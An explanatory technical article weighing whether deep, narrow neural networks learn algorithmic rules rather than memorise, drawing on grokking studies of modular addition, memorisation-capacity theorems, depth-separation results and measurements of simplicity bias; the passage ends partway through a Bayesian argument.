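# Network depth versus width: effects on memorisation and algorithmic generalisation

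## The hypothesis and what a fair test requires

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. With a fixed number of parameters, a designer can build many narrow layers or a few wide ones, and both shapes can often fit the same examples equally well. However, one network may have learned the rule behind the examples, so that it also answers new cases correctly, while another has stored the examples more or less one by one.

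Some AI alignment researchers hypothesise that deep, narrow networks tend to learn the rule, while shallow, wide ones tend to memorise. The idea appears briefly in a LessWrong comment thread under the post "Gradient surfing: the hidden role of regularization". LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* index page lists Jesse Hoogland as the post's author and 6 February 2023 as its date. Hoogland had tried to move a small network from memorising to generalising by perturbing its weights, without the usual penalty on large weights, and had little success.

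In the comments, the user gwern said that shallow, wide networks seem bad in many ways and suggested "skinny" networks with a bias towards depth, which "ought to have inductive biases towards more algorithmic ...". The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan replied that he had not tried them because he wanted to interpret his models, and stacking MLP layers (the plainest kind, explained below) quickly makes a network uninterpretable. He thought that having more layers was probably related to slingshots, which are cycles late in training in which the last layer's weights grow quickly, the error spikes, and the growth then stops.

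Neither commenter offered an experiment on shape. The key phrase is "ought to", and when Chan asked what gwern meant by the "power" of MLPs, the answer was that it was a handwavy term for any of several measures of how much a network can express. So the thread contains a conjecture, with some experience behind it. It breaks down into claims that evidence can bear on:

1. At a given size, deep and narrow networks are more likely than shallow and wide ones to compute the rule behind their training data.
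2. Networks with more layers are more prone to slingshots.
3. Networks become harder to interpret as layers pile up, MLP layers especially.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, slingshots might be common in deep networks but have no influence on which solution training reaches. If depth both favours rules and obscures them, alignment researchers would find it hardest to locate a clean algorithm in the networks most likely to contain one.

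### Layers, depth and width

The simplest layered network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output number is the value of one unit, or neuron. The width *W* of a layer is its number of units, and the depth *L* of the network is the number of layers applied one after another.

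Some authors count only the hidden layers and others count every weight matrix, so a "two-layer network" in a theorem can be the same as a "one-hidden-layer MLP" in an experiment.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, complicate the count further. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or, in toy problems, whole numbers. It carries a vector of *d* numbers for each token, and its width usually means *d*. Each layer has two parts, attention, which moves information between the tokens' vectors, and an MLP, which transforms each vector separately. Both parts have a residual connection, meaning that they add their output to their input. A "one-layer transformer" therefore performs several operations in succession, so a depth of one means something different for a transformer than for an MLP.

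### A table of sums and a circle of angles

Memorisation here means fitting training examples one by one, in a way that doesn't help on unseen examples. Algorithmic generalisation means answering unseen examples correctly by computing the rule that produced the data. One task that illustrates the difference is addition modulo 97, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and taking the remainder after division by 97. For example, 60 + 50 = 110, which leaves a remainder of 13.

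There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible input pairs. Suppose a network trains on a random fifth of them, or 1,882 pairs. A pure lookup table of those pairs scores 100% on the training set but contains no answers for the remaining 7,527. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would get about 1% of the remaining pairs right, or about 78.

A network can also fall between memorising the table and learning the rule. If it stores the table but treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as the same question, it will get about a fifth of the unseen pairs right, since roughly that share have their mirror image in the training set. Such a network has learned that order doesn't matter in addition but is nowhere near able to add, so test accuracy a little above chance is poor evidence that a network has found the rule.

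One method that answers all 9,409 pairs is to place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock with 97 marks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan (the same Chan as in the forum exchange) and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers and found that they used this method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes their network as having one layer and working modulo 113, but the method is the same for 97.

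For a whole number *k*, let $\omega = 2\pi k/97$. The network turns *a* into the angle $\omega a$, which it represents by the cosine and sine of that angle, and does the same with *b*. Its middle layers then combine the two through the school identities for sums of angles:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

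To choose an answer, the network applies the cosine identity again to give each candidate *c* the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* up to a multiple of 97. With *k* = 1, the number 60 is at about 222.7 degrees and 50 is at about 185.6. These angles add up to about 408.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 48.2, the angle of 13. Because angles repeat every full turn, the network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder.

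A single frequency *k* leaves very little margin. The neighbouring wrong answer, 14, scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a small error in the network's arithmetic could reverse their order. At *k* = 30 the same wrong answer scores about −0.36. A network that adds up scores from several frequencies can separate the right answer from all the others, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) accordingly includes a set of key frequencies in its account.

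Nanda and colleagues noticed circular patterns and confirmed the algorithm by analysing the activations and weights and removing parts of the signal at chosen frequencies. This evidence goes beyond test accuracy, which can show that a network computes some rule but not which one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model also uses trigonometric identities to do modular addition with pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which models without attention used algorithms that do not depend on these identities. An experiment that compares a shallow MLP with a deeper transformer may therefore be comparing two algorithms as well as two depths.

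### Equal size is harder than it looks

Adding layers at fixed width also adds parameters, which gives a network more capacity both to memorise examples and to learn general rules. A parameter-matched comparison tests the effect of depth while keeping the parameter count roughly constant, by making deeper networks narrower.

In each layer of a standard transformer of width *d*, attention uses four *d* × *d* matrices, which have 4*d*² parameters. The MLP usually expands each vector to 4*d* units and shrinks it back, which takes another 8*d*². The total is 12*d*² per layer and about 12*Ld*² for *L* layers, leaving out small terms and the embeddings, the table that assigns each token its starting vector. Because this total grows with the square of the width, halving the width allows four times as many layers with the same number of these parameters. The embedding column below assumes a vocabulary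 of 50,000 tokens and a single table shared between input and output.

| Layers | Width *d* | Parameters outside embeddings | Embedding parameters | MLP units in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,536 | 85 million | 77 million | 18,432 |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 38 million | 36,864 |
| 48 | 384 | 85 million | 19 million | 73,728 |
| 48 | 768 | 340 million | 38 million | 147,456 |

The top three networks match in parameter count if embeddings are excluded, as is usual. With embeddings included, the 3-layer network is more than 50% larger than the 48-layer one, so an experimenter has to decide which total matters for the task. The 48-layer network also has four times as many MLP units as the 3-layer one, but its token vectors have a quarter as many dimensions. The network in the bottom row has four times the depth of the 12-layer network at the same width, and therefore four times as many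 non-embedding parameters. If it generalises better, the improvement may come mostly from the extra parameters.

Even a perfectly matched comparison changes two things at once, because the deeper network is also narrower. This is fine for testing gwern's suggestion, which was about that combination. Separating the effect of depth from the effect of width requires a grid of networks, with several widths at each depth.

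A fair test also requires that the deep networks train properly. If every layer in a plain stack multiplies the typical size of the signal by 0.9, 28% of the signal is left after 12 layers and 0.6% after 48. At a factor of 1.1 per layer, the signal grows about threefold over 12 layers and 97-fold over 48. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, pass back through the same layers and can shrink or grow in a similar way. Residual connections, careful starting weights and rescaling between layers all help. Without them, deep networks will do badly for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Experimenters can detect this problem by checking training accuracy. If a deep network cannot fit its training set, its poor test accuracy is no evidence about which kind of solution depth favours.

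Training every network shape with identical settings can also bias the comparison. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, and the same decay setting can shrink a deeper network's output more. In an MLP without added constants whose nonlinear function sets negatives to zero, shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks the output by about 2% with two layers of weights and about 11% with twelve. The best learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, can also shift with shape. A study that tunes these settings on one shape and then applies them to all the others gives that shape an advantage.

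### What a shape can do, what training finds, and when

Arguments about depth often conflate what a network of a given shape can represent, what it learns in training, and how long training takes. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) recommends modular addition with several inputs as a test of "approximation, optimization, and generalization", a similar division.

Representation concerns whether any setting of the weights computes the function. A single transformer layer is enough for addition modulo a prime, as the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered shows. This is mild evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, since one of the best-understood cases of a network finding an algorithm involves about the shallowest transformer possible. It doesn't refute the weaker version, which is about tendencies. A sufficiently large network of the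 same depth could also represent the lookup table, so representation alone doesn't determine which solution training will reach. Representation matters more on tasks that need many sequential steps, where a shallow network may be able only to memorise because it can't represent the rule.

The solution that training finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Sutherland (2023) explains in *Implicit Regularization*, a set of university lecture notes, that there is often more than one way to reach zero training error, and some are awful. Gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error, ends at a particular solution that depends on the choice of algorithm. The forum thread's claim about generalisation concerns inductive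 bias, so theorems about what networks can represent bear on it only indirectly.

Things other than depth can also alter the bias. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes experiments on addition modulo 113, with a random 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) used for training. One intervention bounded the geometry of the network's internal vectors, and another forced the network to combine its two inputs in a way that ignores their order. Either change was expected to let the network bypass the long memorising phase without extra layers. A depth experiment that also changes how layers combine their inputs could accidentally pick up a similar effect.

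Training time also matters, because a network can memorise first and generalise much later. Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trace its discovery to 2021, when researchers training tiny models on toy tasks saw some of them switch from memorising to generalising after much longer training. The grokking delay is the number of steps between high training accuracy and high test accuracy. Suppose one shape groks after 5,000 steps and another after 50,000. An experimenter who stops at 10,000 would report that the first generalises and the second memorises, even though they differ only in speed.

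A snapshot taken during training is even less reliable because a network with poor test accuracy may already contain much of the rule. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The angle-based mechanism grows gradually, and training removes the memorising components later. According to *A Toy Model of Universality*, noise from the memorised solution badly hampers the general one until cleanup. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* offers a way to look for the rule, by isolating the part of the network's output scores that lies along the directions belonging to the key frequencies. The paper hypothesises that in modular addition only the generalising and memorising families of circuits matter much for the error.

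The delay also depends on the data and the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* notes that a larger training fraction tends to speed up grokking, so networks of different shapes have to train on the same fraction of the data. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* compared sums of two, three, four and five numbers and found grokking in every case, but the effect weakened as the number of inputs grew. A difference between shapes on two-number addition may therefore not hold for other tasks. Another comment in the LessWrong thread proposed avoiding the problem by using a task without grokking, in which a network generalises or memorises straight away depending on its settings.

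## Theorems on how much a network of given depth and width can memorise

Theorems on memorisation capacity undermine one intuition behind the hypothesis, at least as far as it concerns what networks can represent. The intuition is that a wide layer seems to have room for many separate examples, while a narrow network has to pass everything through a few units and so might have to find a rule. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of examples with arbitrary labels that a network of a given shape can fit exactly. The labels could come from coin flips, in which case there is no rule to find and the network can only store them.

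The theorems are about MLPs, mostly with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. *N* is the number of examples, *C* is the number of possible labels, and *d* here is the number of coordinates in each input.

### From 2*N* parameters to the square root of *N*

Zhang and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent any labelling of *N* inputs of dimension *d* with 2*N* + *d* parameters, as Yang and Yang recount in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026). The hidden units share *d* weights, which map each input to a point on a line. Each of the *N* units also has its own threshold and output weight. The output can therefore bend once per example along that line, which is enough to fit every label.

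Doing much better requires an assumption about the inputs, because Sontag proved in 1997 that networks with far fewer than *N* parameters cannot memorise every possible set of *N* examples. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the inputs are reasonably spread out. The number of parameters in its construction grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the largest distance between any two inputs to the smallest. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is below 17.

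Under this assumption, about *N*^(2/3) parameters are enough, and the network can be as narrow as three units if its depth grows with *N*. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to memorise a million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. The depth must grow to keep the parameter count this low, because ReLU networks of constant depth need about *N*/log *N* parameters.

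Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters needed to memorise *N* points to about √*N*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network has width 12 and depth about √*N*. This parameter count is close to the minimum because of a bound on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points on which a family of networks can produce every possible labelling. For ReLU networks with *P* parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order *P*², so producing every labelling of *N* points takes at least about √*N* parameters.

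The same paper also covers networks whose depth is at most *L*. They need about *N*/*L* parameters, and a depth-dependent bound on the VC dimension, which Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019, shows that this too is close to the best possible. So no other construction would let a shallow network memorise as much as a deep one with as few parameters.

Vardi and colleagues count only the non-zero weights, however, which lowers their total when they limit the depth. They split the data into *N*/*L*² groups, build a narrow network for each group, and run these networks side by side with no connections between them. With a million examples and a depth of 100, this gives 100 narrow networks and a total width of around 100, again ignoring constants. An ordinary fully connected network of that width and depth would have about a million weights, a hundred times as many as the 10,000 in the theorem.

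Yang and Yang close this gap with a network that can be much narrower at the same depth. They place the inputs in a ball of radius 1, at least a distance δ apart, and count only hidden layers. For a fixed number of input coordinates, their network memorises any such dataset with a width *W* and depth *L* that satisfy

$$W^2L^2\log W = O\big(N(\log(1/\delta)+\log C)\big).$$

If log(1/δ) grows at the same rate as log *N*, and log *C* grows no faster, the logarithms cancel for suitable widths, and *W*²*L*² is of order *N*. The lower bounds show that no ReLU network can memorise *N* points with *W*²*L*² smaller than this by more than logarithmic factors.

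### Packing a dataset into long binary numbers

The construction extends the one by Vardi and colleagues. A single unit first projects every input onto a line and scales the line so that all the points are at least 2 apart. Each point then has a different integer part, which serves as its address.

The designer then sorts the points along the line and cuts them into blocks of *S* neighbours. For each block, the designer writes every address in binary with a fixed number of digits and joins the strings into one long number, *u*. The block's labels go into a second long number, *w*.

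Suppose a block has three points with addresses 5, 9 and 12 and labels 2, 1 and 3. The addresses in four-digit binary are 0101, 1001 and 1100, which join to form 010110011100, or 1,436 in decimal. The labels in two-digit binary are 10, 01 and 11, which join to form 100111, or 39. The pair (1,436, 39) therefore encodes all the addresses and labels the network needs for the block.

The network then gives each input the two numbers for its block, using two graphs that stay flat across each block and change height in the gaps between blocks. Zhang's network needs a bend for every example, but these graphs need only about two per block, so this network can be smaller.

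The remaining layers unpack the numbers. Suppose an input from this block projects to 9.4. One group of layers splits the leading digits off both numbers, which gives address 5 and label 2. A small subnetwork checks whether 9.4 lies between 5 and 6. It does not, so the network adds 0 to a running total. The next group extracts address 9 and label 1. Since 9.4 lies between 9 and 10, the network adds 1. Address 12 does not match, so the final output is 1, the correct label.

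This is almost pure memorisation, since an unseen input that projects to 7.5 matches none of the three addresses and produces an output of 0, which isn't a valid label.

The steps also show where the formula comes from. A ReLU network of width *W* and depth *L* can draw a graph with roughly *W*²*L* bends, so it can handle about that many blocks. The layers that unpack a block read its entries one after another, so a block can hold about *L* examples, up to logarithmic factors. Therefore

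$$\frac{N}{S}\approx W^2L,\qquad S\approx L,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N\approx W^2L^2.$$

Extra width can also let the network unpack several entries at once, but in Yang and Yang's construction, the width roughly doubles with each additional entry unpacked in parallel. Lengthening the list takes a steady amount of extra depth per entry.

### What depth saves

A fully connected network of width *W* and depth *L* has about *W*²*L* parameters. If *W*²*L*² = *N*, the parameter count is about *N*/*L*, which is inversely proportional to depth for a fixed *N*. The table applies this to a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

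| Depth *L* | Width if fully connected (Yang and Yang) | Total width in separate strands (Vardi and colleagues) | Parameters in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the number of parameters is instead fixed at about 100,000, a network of width 100 and depth 10 can memorise about a million examples, while one of width 32 and depth 100 can memorise about ten million. In this theory, deep, narrow networks memorise more examples per parameter, so a designer who wanted to prevent a network from storing a lookup table would make it shallow.

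The constants are large, though. Yang and Yang's formula gives a width of at least 22, so the table's width of 10 shows only how the numbers scale. For a million inputs with ten coordinates each, at least 0.001 apart, and two possible labels, one of the better settings of the formula gives a width of 30 and a depth of 8,371. A fully connected network of that size has about 7.8 million parameters, almost four times as many as Zhang's two-layer network needs. By this calculation, the deep network needs fewer parameters only somewhere above ten million examples.

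A more careful construction could probably lower the count. Vardi and colleagues write that they chose simplicity over better constants, and they suspect that a width of 3 would suffice instead of 12. The ImageNet figure from Park and colleagues is already about a third of the two-layer count. So there is probably a saving for ordinary large datasets, but it is closer to a factor of three than to the factor of fifty between the top and bottom rows of the table.

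The theorems eliminate one explanation for a bias towards rules, that narrow networks learn them because they lack the capacity to memorise. They don't refute the suggestion in the LessWrong thread, since a network that could store ten million coin flips might still learn to add.

### Precision, training and closely spaced points

Weights must be precise to encode long binary numbers. In the width-30 example, each block holds 90 examples and each address takes 56 binary digits, so the packed number for one block's addresses is 5,040 digits long. Neural networks usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. Rounding the packed number to 32 significant bits would not preserve even the first address.

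Vardi and colleagues prove that any network that memorises *N* points with far fewer than *N* parameters needs many bits per parameter. If each of *P* parameters has *B* bits, a network of fixed shape has at most 2^(*PB*) different settings, while a million yes-or-no labels can form 2^1,000,000 different patterns. At 16 bits per parameter, the network in the table with 10,000 parameters has only 160,000 bits, so it cannot produce most of these patterns. It would need at least 100 bits per parameter to produce them all. The network with 100,000 parameters has 1.6 million bits, so this argument does not rule it out.

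With 16-bit weights, a network of any shape needs at least 62,500 parameters to memorise a million arbitrary binary labels. Depth may help a network get closer to this minimum, but cannot lower it. This is probably the theory's most important limitation as a guide to real networks, because the large reductions in parameter count all come from storing more information in each weight than practical weights can hold.

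No one in this line of work has shown that training finds these solutions. The proofs construct them by sorting the data, packing the numbers and setting the weights by hand. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can reach a memorising network with far fewer than *N* parameters. Five years later, Yang and Yang say the question is still open for their own bounds and warn that the packing may be sensitive to numerical errors. It would be surprising if ordinary training found a 5,040-digit code, though a trained network might memorise in some less brittle way.

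The number of parameters needed also depends on how far apart the inputs are. The closer two inputs are, the more digits it takes to tell their addresses apart, and Yang and Yang's lower bound on *W*²*L* rises with log(1/δ), where δ is the separation, until it reaches order *N*. From then on, the parameter count is about *N* at any depth, so deep networks lose their advantage. This requires log(1/δ) to be at least of order *N*, which for a million examples means a separation with hundreds of thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Inputs stored at normal precision are never that close unless they are identical, so this limit matters little in practice.

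The advantage also disappears if the labels can be any real numbers in an interval and the network has to match them exactly, because fitting every combination of *N* independent real values takes at least *N* adjustable parameters. Vardi and colleagues point out that if an error of ε is acceptable, the interval can be divided into about 1/ε classes, and the number of parameters needed then grows only with log(1/ε).

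### Narrow memorisers on unseen data

Park and colleagues caution that better memorisation need not mean better generalisation. In their image experiments, shallow and wide networks often generalised better at similar training accuracy. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) proved that narrow networks that memorise their training data sometimes cannot generalise.

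Their theorem covers any procedure that turns a training set into a memorising ReLU network no wider than a fixed width *w*. For each such procedure, there is some number of input coordinates *n* greater than *w*, and a distribution of examples with *n* coordinates, on which the resulting network is at most 51% accurate, however deep it is and however many training examples it gets. A positive distance separates the distribution's two classes. The classes are equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

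The proof uses a solid ball and a thin shell of equal volume around it. Points in the ball have one label and points in the shell have the other. A first layer with *w* units reduces each input's *n* coordinates to *w* numbers, and later layers cannot recover the lost information. The network therefore gives the same output for all inputs that the first layer maps to the same *w* numbers. When *n* is much larger than *w*, almost every such set of inputs contains nearly equal amounts of both labels, so any label the network gives the set is wrong for about half its points.

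The proof requires the number of coordinates *n* to be about 1,100 times the width *w*. For a network of width 12, that is more than 13,000 coordinates, and the gap between the ball and the shell is then only about 0.005% of the ball's radius. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 coordinates, the proof covers only networks of width 1 or 2. The paper's abstract concludes that a memorising network must be at least as wide as the dimension of the data to generalise. That is a fair summary only if generalisation must be guaranteed for all distributions.

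The argument also doesn't depend on the network having memorised anything. It applies to every network of width *w*, including one designed with full knowledge of the ball and the shell. So the theorem shows that a narrow first layer can prevent a network from representing a rule, which counts against extreme versions of the "skinny" design. It doesn't show that narrow networks tend to learn lookup tables instead of rules they can represent.

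A second theorem in the paper drops the restriction on width. It assumes that the two classes are some distance apart and that the probability density has an upper limit. For any training set from such a distribution, Yu and colleagues construct a network with about √*N* parameters that fits every training example but is at most 51% accurate overall. They adapt the construction by Vardi and colleagues so that nearly all unseen points of one class get the wrong label. The theorem proves that networks of near-minimal size can memorise the training set and generalise poorly, but it does not establish how often training would produce one.

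The paper's positive result is more useful for thinking about depth. For any distribution whose two classes are a fixed distance apart, *N*_D is the smallest number of parameters with which networks can fit every sample, however large. Yu and colleagues prove that a network with at most *N*_D parameters will very probably generalise if it fits a sample of about *N*_D² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy. Such a network has too little capacity to fit that much data by storing it. Finding the network may be infeasible in practice, since they also show that no efficient algorithm can do so in general unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is widely doubted.

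The square in that result comes from the VC dimension, which can grow with the square of the parameter count *P* when depth is unlimited. With a limit of *L* layers, it grows only as *P* times *L*, again up to logarithmic factors. By the same reasoning, a network with 100,000 parameters and 10 layers would need on the order of a million examples before a good fit guaranteed generalisation, and one with 100 layers would need about ten million. Trained networks regularly generalise from far less data than these pessimistic guarantees require, but at equal size the guarantees require less data for a shallower network.

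## Theory of what depth lets a network compute and which functions it favours

Since a deep, narrow network has enough capacity to store a lookup table, any tendency to learn rules must come from something other than a lack of capacity. Depth may help because many rules take several steps to compute. Each layer can build on the results of the previous one, so a deep network can carry out a long procedure, while a shallow network has to reach the answer in a few steps however wide it is. For some functions, a shallow network must therefore be enormously larger than a deep one. Theoretical results are more mixed on whether training favours these functions.

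### Folding a line ten times

The best-known example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It uses a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it on this interval:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Applying the function to its own output folds the graph again. Each side of the tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second application turns each side into a complete tent, and two straight pieces become four. Ten applications produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A deep network can do this with ten hidden layers of two units each, or 20 units in all. (Telgarsky counts two layers per tent, because his version has an extra ReLU that changes nothing on this interval.)

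In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can bend the graph in only one place. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units. Counting weights and biases, the deep network has 61 parameters and the shallow one has 3,070.

Extra width adds functions together, while extra depth feeds one function into another. Adding a function with *p* pieces to one with *q* pieces gives at most *p* + *q* pieces, but feeding one into the other can give *p* × *q*.

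Telgarsky also turned the example into a classification task, with evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The 20-unit network labels 1,024 such points perfectly. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units can switch between labels only about a hundred times along the line, so it gets at most about 55% of them right. To label every point correctly, it would need roughly one bend per point, which is close to storing each label separately. The deep network can be small here only because the labels follow a rule, which the shallow network can't exploit.

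However, the same trick also helps networks memorise. The NYU Tandon lecture notes *The role of depth* (2022) describe the repeated tent as a way of extracting binary digits. The construction by Vardi and colleagues in the previous section uses a similar device to unpack its stored labels. Depth makes sequential computation more efficient, including the computation needed to read a packed lookup table.

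### How general the gap is

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proved that for every whole number *k*, a ReLU network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units can exactly compute some function that no ReLU network with at most *k* layers and 2^*k* units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. The shallower network's unit limit grows exponentially with *k*, but it exceeds the deep network's unit count only from *k* = 13, where the theorem compares a network of 4,402 layers with networks of at most 13.

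The functions are also unusually steep. After ten folds the graph has a slope of 1,024, so moving the input by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, avoided such extreme slopes by using functions of many inputs, and found an exponential gap between two-layer and three-layer networks. According to the NYU Tandon notes, proving similar gaps for networks with four or more layers would mean progress on old open problems about Boolean circuits, so the lack of such proofs is only weak evidence that the gaps don't exist.

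A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that the tent network is fragile. The notes reproduce an experiment by Hanin and Rolnick in which tiny noise in the weights destroys most of the pieces. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) explains that small changes to a repeated map can change its behaviour completely. For example, if the tent is only half as high, repeating it never gives more than two pieces. Gradient descent would have to bring all ten layers close to the right shape before most of the benefit appeared.

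### Rounds of lookup in a transformer

For transformers, the theory concerns tasks much closer to ordinary reasoning. In each layer, attention lets all tokens look up information from one another at the same time, so a transformer with *L* layers has *L* rounds of lookup, however long the input is.

Suppose a network is given a list of shuffles of five cups and must output where each cup ends up. The obvious method takes one step per shuffle. A faster one combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 shuffles to one. Doubling the input adds only one round, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length.

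Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method for any regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. For inputs of length *n*, the construction needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for 1,024 symbols, and a 32-layer transformer can handle 64 symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding.)

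The paper also covers graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph. The transformer first records which points are directly linked. It then finds every pair joined by a path of up to two links, by checking whether some midpoint is linked to both. Repeating this step extends the search to paths of up to four links, then eight, and so on. With 32 layers, this works for 128 points. But for *n* points the construction needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for 128 points. The paper's figure of 2.1 billion points for an 80-layer model would require about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so it isn't a practical estimate.

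The limits on shallow transformers depend on unproven assumptions. If the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which contains the cup problem, and NL, which contains connectivity in graphs with one-way links. If so, fixed-depth transformers can't solve these problems at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that widening the transformers doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

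Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task with *k* successive lookups. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first hop goes from the final a to the previous a and reads the next letter, b. The second hop goes from that b to the b before it and reads the next letter, c. A transformer can do *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, so 11 layers are enough for a thousand hops. Once every position stores where one hop leads, the next layer can read the pointer stored at that destination to find where two hops lead, and the layer after that can find where four lead. A one-layer transformer that writes out its intermediate steps as text needs at least a thousand tokens for a thousand hops, unless it is very wide.

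The matching lower bound assumes the "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture, which is that computers each holding a small part of a graph need about log *N* rounds of messages to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of half the size. The bound also requires the transformer's width times its number of attention heads to grow more slowly than *k*. In Sanford and colleagues' model, the MLPs can compute anything, so a transformer as wide as its input is long could gather the whole input in one vector and compute the answer at once. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the same kind of conditional limit to a wider class of graph problems.

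These theorems are probably the best theoretical support for the first claim in the LessWrong thread. A big enough shallow network can always store the answers for a given input length, but if the assumptions hold, a shallow network of reasonable size can't follow the rule at every length. A shallow transformer that fits long training examples of the cup problem may therefore have learned something other than the rule. The transformers that both teams trained roughly follow the predicted depth limits. But this applies only to rules with many dependent steps, which excludes addition modulo 97, since one transformer layer is enough for it.

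### Sampling networks at random

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't prove that training will find the compact deep network. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, which researchers can measure.

One way to measure which functions a network favours is to set its weights at random, without training, and record the function it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this 100 million times for networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 binary answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The share of samples that give a function *f* estimates *P*(*f*), the network's prior probability for that function.

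Some lists of outputs turn up repeatedly, and these are the simple ones. If every function were equally likely, the same list would almost never turn up twice. The researchers measured a list's complexity, *K*, by how far a standard compression method can shorten it. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already found that in ReLU networks the probability of a function, *P*(*f*), falls exponentially as *K* rises, however they drew the random weights.

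Whether such a bias is strong enough depends on how many complex functions there are. Roughly 2^*K* functions have complexity *K*. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−*aK*), then together they have a probability proportional to

$$2^{K}\times 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}.$$

At *a* = 1 the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. At *a* = 0.8, functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20, even though each one is much less likely.

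Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, and drawing larger random weights. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on them, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the correct function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex. With the largest weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that was not enough to outweigh the huge number of complex functions. In the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), they conclude that successful networks have a bias that exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

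Random sampling says something about training because of a simple application of Bayes' rule. Among networks that fit a training set *S* perfectly, the share that compute the true rule is

$$P(\text{rule}\mid S)=\frac{P(\text{rule})}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}.$$

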